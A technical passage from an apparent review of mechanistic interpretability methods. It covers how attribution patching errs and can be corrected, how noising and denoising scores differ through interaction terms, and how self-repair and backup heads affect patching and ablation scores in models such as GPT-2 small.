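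Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*. His idea was to treat a patch as a small, local change to the network. As before, $a$ and $a'$ are a component's activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. The gradient $\nabla_a Y(x)$ gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activation changes, with the prompt held fixed. A first-order Taylor expansion then predicts the patched output:

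$$Y(x;\, c \leftarrow x') \approx Y(x) + (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a Y(x)$$

Substituting this into the noising score, and doing the same for denoising, gives two estimates:

$$\hat N(c) = (a - a')\cdot \nabla_a Y(x), \qquad \hat D(c) = (a - a')\cdot \nabla_a Y(x')$$

They differ only in the run that supplies the gradient. Both would be exact if the output were a linear function of the activation.

The gradient estimate needs one forward pass on each prompt to get all the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients for every component. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes per prompt pair. Patching every head of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 positions would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute. Fast estimates are more necessary for larger models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter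 model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position.

Nanda intended attribution patching to generate hypotheses, which researchers would then test by running exact patches on the highest-scoring components. Inflated estimates do little harm because the exact patches correct them. But an important component with an estimate near zero will be missed, because it won't be selected for exact patching.

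### When the gradient is near zero but the effect is large

Suppose that a head copies whichever name it attends to, and that $a$ is the attention score that favours "Mary" over "John". The head gives "Mary" a share $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ of its attention and "John" the rest. If full attention to "Mary" contributes 4 to the logit difference and full attention to "John" contributes −4, then

$$Y = 8\,\sigma(a) - 4$$

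Let $a = 6$ on the original prompt and $a' = 0$ on the counterfactual. The head's attention to "Mary" falls from 99.8% to 50%, and $Y$ falls from 3.98 to 0, so the real noising score is 3.98. But the curve is almost flat at $a = 6$, with a gradient of only 0.0197, so the estimate is $6 \times 0.0197 = 0.12$. Another component with a linear effect of 0.5 would rank higher. The denoising estimate is too high, because the gradient at $a' = 0$ is 2, which gives $6 \times 2 = 12$.

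Gradients can also count an effect twice. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a product whose two factors both depend on the same input, as the queries and keys in attention do. With $Y = (4a)(5a)$, $a = 3$ and $a' = 0$, the real score is 180. The gradient is 120, and multiplying it by the change in $a$, which is 3, gives an estimate of 360.

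### Earlier repairs

In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that saturated attention of this kind caused many of the missed components in Pythia-12B, especially among queries and keys. Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly after each query or key patch and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

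They also identified cancellation as a cause of missed components. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the true total is 0.2. A 10% error that makes the indirect effect −1.98 shrinks the estimated total to 0.02. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

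AtP\* combines both repairs but can still miss components. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the low-scoring components and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on undetected effects.

Integrated gradients, an older method for attributing outputs to inputs, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along the path from $a$ to $a'$. With enough points, multiplying this average by the displacement gives the real change in output. In the attention example, four evenly spaced points ($a$ = 0.75, 2.25, 3.75 and 5.25) give 3.98. A single gradient at the midpoint gives 2.17, which is much better than 0.12 or 12. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) likewise finds that midpoint gradients come close to the real effect of patching a whole state at the position where the model gives its answer.

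*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to attribution patching. It scores edges, the connections between components, by averaging gradients as it blends the two inputs. All activations change together, so the method needs only a few passes in total, but each score also reflects changes in other components. The method is essential when the metric is the KL divergence from the original output distribution. That divergence is at its minimum on the original prompt, so every ordinary gradient estimate is zero. Averaging doesn't fully remove saturation, because a straight path can still pass through flat regions. *EAP-GP* (2025) instead chooses each step of the path to avoid these regions.

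Edin and colleagues studied a case that looks similar but is not an error of the estimate. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information. Lowering one attention score moves the weight to the other position, and the output stays the same. With attention weights $s_k$, and $g_k$ for the effect of each weight on the output, the gradient for attention score $u_j$ is

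$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial u_j} = s_j \sum_{k} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

which vanishes when the positions that receive attention have equal $g_k$. An exact patch of one score would find almost no effect either. Only changing both scores reveals that they matter. Edin and colleagues flatten the attention weights during the backward pass to approximate this joint effect. Their method, GIM, did well at finding whole circuits, but it should not be expected to reproduce single-component patching scores.

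### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the size of the error from the next term of the Taylor expansion. Write $\delta = a' - a$, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. Then

$$N(c) = \hat N(c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta - \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \frac{L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}$$

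where $L_3$ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the path. In the product example, the second-order term is $\tfrac12 \times 9 \times 40 = 180$, and subtracting it from 360 gives exactly 180.

The Hessian here covers everything between the patched component and the output. A simpler correction would use only the local curvature, that of the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

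Their reliability score compares the second-order term with the estimate itself:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat N(c)|}$$

A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means that curvature could change its size or even its sign. The score is 0.5 in the product example and about 3 in the attention example. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. The score is therefore useful for deciding which components to check, but unreliable for judging any one of them.

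Zhang and Wang correct an estimate using the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, which they compute with a second backward pass to avoid building the full matrix. One correction is not always enough. In the attention example, it raises the estimate from 0.12 to 0.47, still far from 3.98, because the steep part of the curve further along is hard to predict from the curve's shape at $a = 6$. Their multi-step version divides the path into $K$ parts and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$. With five steps, the estimate in the example is 3.91.

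They tested the corrections on attention heads. For the five heads with the largest exact effects, the average error as a percentage of the range of exact scores was:

| Model and task | Gradient alone | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
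| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction works well on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error, and five steps improve only modestly on the plain estimate. On factual recall, large errors remain with every method. Integrated gradients along one head's path should approach the exact score as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M IOI, 35 points left an error of 18.5%, no better than 10 points. Curvature may therefore not fully explain the error. Part of the remaining error may come from a mismatch between the patch being estimated and the exact patch used as the reference.

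Integrated gradients for each head of Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching of the same 1,024 heads needs only 1,024 forward passes, so for individual heads, integrated gradients are a benchmark for accuracy and save no compute. Zhang and Wang describe obtaining the corrections for all components from one shared Hessian-vector product, but this product also contains cross terms between components, which the formula for a single patch leaves out.

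The error also depends on the kind of component. In Pythia-410M, the plain estimate had a median error of 4.1% for heads and 45.4% for the residual stream, consistent with Nanda's warning that the method works for small activations and fails for large ones. For neurons, the median error was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it, because measuring after the function leaves one less nonlinearity to approximate.

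Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small ranked seventh on IOI by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A map of only the top 20 by gradient estimate would have omitted it. Its reliability score of 1.32 indicated the problem, and one correction moved it up to 12th.

### Learning the error from exact patches

A few exact patches can also show how far the estimates are off, without second derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components with high, middling and low estimates, takes the median error, and adds it to every estimate it does not check. It uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

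On the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, 256 exact patches per layer lowered the mean error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The patched neurons have to be a representative sample. Shifting the estimates by the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates made the mean error on IOI almost twice as high as with no shift.

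However, adding the same constant to many scores cannot change their order relative to each other, only relative to components with exact scores. Guided-AP and simply checking the large estimates both found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the gain was in the accuracy of the remaining scores.

A separate correction for each component can change how the components rank. A component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so its average error on calibration prompts predicts its average error on new ones. Correcting for this error cut the error of the average head scores by 75% to 79% for factual completion in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The increase probably occurred because the calibration runs patched heads on prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts were not typical of other prompts.

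*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) tested an even simpler correction, multiplying every gradient estimate by the same factor. The experiment used a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, with its activations divided into 32 components, one for each combination of layer and position. For large interventions, saturation made the real responses smaller than the gradient estimates. The estimates explained 81.8% of the variance in responses to new interventions before scaling and 96.0% afterwards. A map fitted directly to measured interventions reached 96.9%. Eight measurements were enough to bring the scaled estimates to 94.8%.

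So most of the error in this network was in scale. Multiplying all the scores by a single positive factor, like normalising a row, cannot correct a wrong ranking, but it does help to express the gap between two scores in real units. If a single factor leaves a clear error on new interventions, Erramilli recommends fitting separate factors for groups of components, or adding terms for pairs of components that act together.

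### Agreement with exact patches

Studies that compare the two methods report very different levels of agreement. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak match for edges, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 and estimates about twice as large as the real effects. Attribution patching still recovered much of the circuits that researchers had already mapped by hand, since finding the most important parts takes less accuracy than scoring every part correctly.

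The same contrast appears at a much larger scale in Llama-3.1-70B. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates with exact patches for the model's 5,120 heads on an abstract pattern-completion task. The Pearson correlation was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.60. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. Pinier and colleagues conclude that the estimate is good enough for selecting important heads, but that the two methods' complete rankings are not interchangeable.

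Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so a few heads with large effects can dominate it. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so a swap between two heads with almost no effect counts as much as a swap at the top. Neither coefficient says whether the right component came first, as two invented rows show:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
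| Row A, exact | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | | |
| Row A, estimate | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.9997 | 0.0 |
| Row B, exact | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | | |
| Row B, estimate | 1.80 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

In row A, the estimate identifies h1 even though the Spearman correlation is zero. In row B, it does well on both measures but picks the wrong component. Whether the estimate picks the right component depends on the size of its errors relative to the margin, which is 1.96 in row A and only 0.20 in row B. A 95% overlap in the top 20 doesn't guarantee the right component either, because overlap doesn't measure the order within the 20.

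Good agreement in one model is also weak evidence of good agreement in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction in five ways, including using synonyms, deleting it and reversing directions ("left" for "right"), and patched the attention output of individual layers. For Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, gradient estimates and exact patches had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero.

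Reversing directions in the instruction gave the worst result in $\pi_{0.5}$. The gradient estimate was positive and larger than for any other change to the instruction, but exact patching gave a negative effect. Leaving these cases out raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.25, so they were not the sole cause of the disagreement. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that the error builds up over the nonlinear layers between the patch and the output, since early layers were among the worst affected. The two models differ in how they feed the instruction into the robot's movements, but also in other ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference made the gradients fail.

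## How do other components change the score of the one being patched?

Exact patching avoids the errors of a gradient estimate, but a component's score still depends on the state of the rest of the network. That state differs between noising and denoising, so the two directions of patching can rank components differently.

### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the difference between the two scores as a quantity in its own right. Measuring it takes four forward passes, two without a patch and two with one:

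$$I(c) = Y(x) - Y(x;\, c \leftarrow x') - Y(x';\, c \leftarrow x) + Y(x')$$

Substituting the definitions of the noising and denoising scores gives

$$N(c) = D(c) + I(c)$$

The denoising score $D(c)$ is the component's effect when everything else runs on the counterfactual prompt. The interaction term $I(c)$ is the change in that effect when everything else switches to the original prompt. The invented head from the first section has a noising score of 1.4 and a denoising score of 0.7. Its interaction term is therefore 0.7, so half of its noising score depends on the state of other components.

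Two logic gates show the extreme cases. Suppose a component supplies one input to a gate and the rest of the network supplies the other. Both inputs are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual.

| Gate | $Y(x)$ | $Y(x; c \leftarrow x')$ | $Y(x'; c \leftarrow x)$ | $Y(x')$ | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

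Removing one input switches an AND gate off, but restoring one input in the counterfactual run has no effect, so the component's entire noising score comes from interaction. Restoring either input switches an OR gate on, but removing one has no effect because the other remains. A positive interaction term therefore suggests that a component needs others to have its effect, and a negative one suggests that others can produce the same effect.

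The gates also show that noising scores do not divide an effect into shares. Each input of the AND gate scores 1, so the scores sum to 2, although the gap between the prompts is only 1. The inputs of the OR gate both score 0, although together they account for the whole gap.

### What limits the interaction

Let $\delta_c$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything else in the residual stream at the point where the component writes to it. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns this residual stream into the output. The four runs place the stream at the corners of a parallelogram $P$. One corner is its value on the counterfactual prompt, and the others add $\delta_c$, $\delta_B$ or both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

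$$I(c) = \delta_c^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |I(c)| \le \lVert\delta_c\rVert\, \lVert\delta_B\rVert\, \max_{z \in P} \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi(z) \rVert$$

where $\bar H$ is the Hessian of $\Psi$ averaged over the parallelogram, and the norm of the Hessian is the strongest curvature in any direction.

The proof compares the change in $\Psi$ along two parallel sides of the parallelogram formed by $\delta_c$ and $\delta_B$. Both sides are the displacement $\delta_c$, with everything else at its original value for the noising score and at its counterfactual value for the denoising score. The scores differ only if the slope along $\delta_c$ changes as the stream moves along $\delta_B$. That rate of change is a second derivative, and integrating it over the parallelogram gives the interaction.

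The interaction is zero if either displacement is zero, meaning that the component or everything else has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of the two displacements add, as they do when $\Psi$ is linear over the parallelogram. Otherwise, the bound may be far above the true interaction, because it uses the largest curvature at any point and in any direction. It is still an upper limit, so it can be used in a guarantee about rankings.

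Errors in gradient estimates come from a different curvature, $\delta_c^\top H \delta_c$, which is measured along the component's own displacement. For example, the AND gate can be written as $Y = cb$, where $b$ is the other input. This is linear in $c$, so the gradient estimates of both scores are exact, but the interaction term is 1. The curvature bound is also 1 here, so the bound can be tight. Agreement between attribution patching and exact patching is therefore not evidence that a component acts independently.

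### How far the two rankings disagree

For subject-verb agreement, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.996 between noising and denoising scores, so the direction of patching hardly mattered. The correlation was 0.509 for IOI with a counterfactual made of unrelated names, and only 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium.

The scores of individual heads in GPT-2 small show where the rankings part. These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets:

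| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | +0.54 |
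| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

Head 9.9 resembles an input to an OR gate. Restoring it alone in the counterfactual run raises the logit difference by 2.58, but replacing it in the original run lowers the difference by only 0.29. Head 9.6 also copies the right name to the output, yet its noising score is negative. A researcher who used noising alone would conclude that 9.6 is one of the most harmful heads in the network.

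The induction and duplicate token heads, which help to detect the repeated name, behave like inputs to an AND gate. So does S-inhibition head 8.6, which uses their information. The counterfactual prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one head from this chain doesn't give the later heads information they can use. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them, head 5.5, does under denoising. Only heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 and 10.0 are in the top ten of both rankings.

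If this row of a map can list only one component, noising selects head 8.6 and denoising selects head 9.9. The gap between the top two scores is 0.13 for noising and 1.49 for denoising. These scores are averages over prompt pairs, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

A closer counterfactual shrinks the displacements and therefore the bound. When the researchers swapped key words for similar ones instead of using unrelated names, the interaction terms nearly disappeared and the rankings almost agreed. But noising then ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second. Zhang and Nanda did find 5.5 by denoising after a word swap, so the direction of patching or the details of the swap probably matter too. Reducing the interaction made the scores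 easier to interpret but hid heads that contribute almost entirely through interaction.

### Patching several components together

The interaction term compares one component with everything else at once. To find out which other components are involved, an experimenter has to patch several together. For two components $A$ and $B$, the joint noising score is

$$N(A, B) = N(A) + N(B) + X(A, B)$$

where $X(A,B)$ is the cross-interaction, the change in one component's noising score once the other has already been patched. For a larger set $C$, the theorem adds a term for every subset $T$ of two or more components:

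$$N(C) = \sum_{c \in C} N(c) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} X(T)$$

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million such subsets, so nobody can measure every term separately.

For OR and AND gates, the cross-interaction $X$ has the opposite sign to the interaction term. If $A$ and $B$ are the two inputs of an OR gate, each scores 0 alone and the pair scores 1, so $X = +1$. If they are the inputs of an AND gate, each scores 1 alone and the pair also scores 1, so $X = -1$.

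Cross-interactions can make a larger intervention less harmful than a smaller one. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their counterfactual values lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the larger patch lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit have a joint noising score of 1.44, so they raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact. But their cross-interaction with the circuit is −2.52, so once the circuit heads have been patched, the other heads' original activations push the network towards the wrong name, and replacing them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

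All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with an early head (duplicate token, induction or previous token) have negative cross-interactions, as expected for successive steps in a chain. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions, and patching S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by both negative name movers. The heads' individual interaction terms could not have separated these two relationships, because they are positive for all the early heads and negative name movers.

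Vaidyanathan and colleagues found something similar among the early MLPs of GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which need an ending above 32. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. Earlier work had described these layers as a chain. The positive cross-interaction suggests that MLP 2 also partly compensates for the loss of MLP 1, so a map of single-layer scores understates how much the two matter together.

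### Self-repair

An ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt, as noising does. After an ablation, later components often change in ways that offset part of the damage. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect in 2023, when they ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, but the more general name is self-repair.

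Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as a component's direct effect minus the drop in the correct token's logit when that component is ablated. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit, without counting any response from later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair of individual heads in several model families on ordinary text, especially in later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect removed by ablation.

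Part of it comes from the rescaling step before the output, LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost direct effect subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other head or neuron changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough figure.

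Erasure is another cause. If an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the early component can also remove the subtraction, in which case the logit falls by only 0.3. In more than 40% of the cases studied in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of the direct effect of one head, though which neuron did so varied between prompts.

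Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of response is already present in the intact network. They asked four models whether a statement was true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these core neurons gradually between their values on a statement and on its false or true counterpart. At each step they measured the noising score of a later neuron or direction $r$. It followed a line:

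$$E_r(\lambda) = o_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the core has its original value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at its counterfactual value, while $o_r$ and $\gamma_r$ are constants. When the slope is negative, $r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the answer less as the core signal weakens. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the values at intermediate settings, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

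On this account, a backup already responds in proportion to the main signal, rather than switching on in response to damage. Ablation changes that signal, and the backup's response changes with it. This explains why a component's score can change when the experimenter alters another component. The test supports a smooth response within the natural range of the core's activation, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might also fit. Their main experiment covers only one task with a one-word answer.

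### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair on IOI into three sources. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the name that the network is about to predict, so they subtract less when that prediction weakens. Other heads and MLP layers may contribute more, and the final rescaling also changes. The loss that reaches the output is then

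$$\text{output loss} = \text{lost direct effect} - \text{released suppression} - \text{backup response} - \text{rescaling}$$

The terms add up to the total change in the output, apart from small numerical residuals, because every change falls into one of them. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest heads that retrieve the right name produced 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the backup response for 0.51, and rescaling for the remaining 0.14 or so.

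They then compared Pythia models after ablating enough heads in each to remove a direct effect of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the entire loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its original logit difference. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 logits of the loss remained. The smaller model had 1.1 logits of suppression to release, compared with 0.2 in the larger one.

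Heads can compensate even when the net response is small. When the researchers held selected backup heads in the largest model at their original outputs, the loss grew by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. Some responses may be cancelling others. For this task, ablation scores understate the importance of retrieval heads most in the small models that researchers usually study, so a correction measured in a small model would not apply to a large one.

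### Finding backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by ablating all three name movers together and looking for heads whose direct effect grew. Scores from the intact network give little help in finding backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component. The interaction term can also fail to detect it. If the backup's activation is the same on both prompts while the main heads are working, $\delta_c$ is zero, so both patching scores and their difference are also zero.

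Their method, CoAx, starts from a set $S$ of primary components supplied by the researcher. It measures the effect of ablating a candidate $u$ in the intact network and again after ablating $S$, and ranks candidates by the increase:

$$\text{CoAx}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ ablated}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{network intact})$$

The effect size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the resulting logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's original probability. Computing it does not require knowing the right answer. The logit changes combine every order of interaction between $u$ and $S$, so the method captures pairs, triples and larger groups without measuring each one separately.

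In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers reduced the IOI logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the two groups' separate effects combined. CoAx recovered the backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best score computed from the intact network had a ROC-AUC of 0.665, and effect size measured only after the ablation had one of 0.758.

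Gong and colleagues also tested whether any equally damaging ablation would expose the same heads. They used 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and effect on the output. Starting from these sets, CoAx averaged only 0.40, so the recovery depends on which heads are missing. The researchers then ablated the name movers and fixed the eight heads CoAx ranked highest to their outputs in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for fixing random heads, although the random result varied widely.

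A measure that uses knowledge of what the backups should do, the growth in each head's direct effect on the two names, does even better, at 0.971. CoAx is more useful when that information is missing, but the evidence for it beyond the IOI backups is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, its scores agreed in direction with separately measured repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. CoAx also needs a correct primary set to start from.

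Pairwise patching shows that the known backup heads can compensate strongly as a group even if several of them barely respond. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have almost the same noising score whether or not the name movers are present, even though their interaction terms are negative. Head 10.2 has a small interaction term of −0.07, but its noising score rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are patched. Head 11.2 changes from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (+0.24). The noising scores of all eight heads rise by about 1.06 in total, and head 11.2 accounts for 0.60 of that.

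### When patching and ablation measure different things

Disagreement between patching and ablation is not always a sign of repair. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026), the same disagreement appears in a model whose components do not affect one another at all. Each component $i$ adds an amount $m_i(x)$ to a score, and the sign of the total determines the decision:

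$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i m_i(x)$$

On input $B$, a patch from input $A$ replaces $m_i(B)$ with $m_i(A)$ and an ablation replaces it with zero, so the score changes by

$$\text{patching: } m_i(A) - m_i(B), \qquad \text{ablation: } -m_i(B)$$

Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while ablation measures the size of its contribution on one of them. The size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. For example, a component that contributes 10 on both inputs has no patching effect but a large ablation effect.

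The reverse can happen when two components each contribute 2.5 on input $A$ and −0.5 on input $B$, and the baseline $s_0$ is zero. The totals are 5 and −1, so the inputs get opposite decisions.

| Intervention on one component | Score on $A$ | Score on $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −1 |
| Patch from $A$ into $B$ | 5 | 2 |
| Ablate | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Patching either component into $B$ flips $B$'s decision, but ablating either one leaves both decisions unchanged. The other component's contribution is the same throughout, although the unchanged decisions could look like compensation for the ablation. The interaction term is also zero, since noising and denoising both give a score of 3.

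Khemais found a similar pattern in a small transformer trained to look up values by key, with one of two markers indicating that it should translate the key first. Patching the output of the first MLP layer between the two formats changed the answer in 85% of cases, and the median patch slightly overshot the target output. After Khemais ablated the weights that produced that output, the network still answered 57% of inputs correctly in the format that had received the patches. The layer's high patching score correctly reflected its ability to change the decision, but not every correct answer required the layer.

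The distinction matters especially for zero ablation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. On the scale Ahmad and colleagues use, setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -2$ for a true statement, twice as far from the midpoint as the counterfactual value. For a false statement, it gives $\lambda = +2$, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it.

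Real transformers depart from this additive model even within one layer. An MLP reads the residual stream after the attention heads have written to it, so ablating a head also changes the MLP's output. If $r$ is the stream that the MLP reads, $\eta$ the part of it removed by the ablation and $g$ the combined effect of normalisation and the MLP, the change that the additive model omits is

$$\Delta = g(r - \eta) - g(r) \approx -Dg(r)\,\eta$$

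where $Dg(r)$ is the matrix of first derivatives. The approximation error is at most proportional to $\lVert\eta\rVert^2$ if the curvature of $g$ is bounded. Across 39 ablations in the small transformers, larger interactions went with poorer predictions from the additive model, with a rank correlation of −0.83. An apparent cutoff between good and poor predictions in the first 14 ablations failed when Khemais tested the other 25. No threshold from these experiments can certify that an interaction is small enough to ignore.

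### Interaction as information

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should not try to remove the interaction term from their scores. They follow work in epidemiology that studies interactions between causes as findings in their own right. Ranking by the denoising score removes the term, but it also removes most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Those heads contribute to the behaviour even though they cannot produce it alone.

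In GPT-2 small, the interaction term separates groups of heads with known roles. It is strongly negative for the name movers and positive for the heads that detect the repetition and pass that information on. Combined with the denoising score, it also identifies the negative name movers, which are harmful in both directions of patching. A large term of either sign indicates that the component's score depends on the prompts and on the rest of the network.

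The evidence for inferring components' roles from these numbers comes mainly from one unusually well-studied circuit, whose heads Wang and colleagues had already grouped by function. In a network whose functions are spread over many components, each interaction term would mix several relationships, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that it would be hard to interpret. They see interaction terms as a way to narrow the search for groups worth patching together, not as a replacement for it. Reporting both scores takes only one more patched run per component and prompt pair, and shows which entries in a map depend on the direction of patching.

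## How does overlap between concepts contaminate a map?

A score can also be misleading because the directions of two concepts overlap. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular, and a language model may well need more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap. This can work because concepts are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input, and absent concepts don't interfere with those present.

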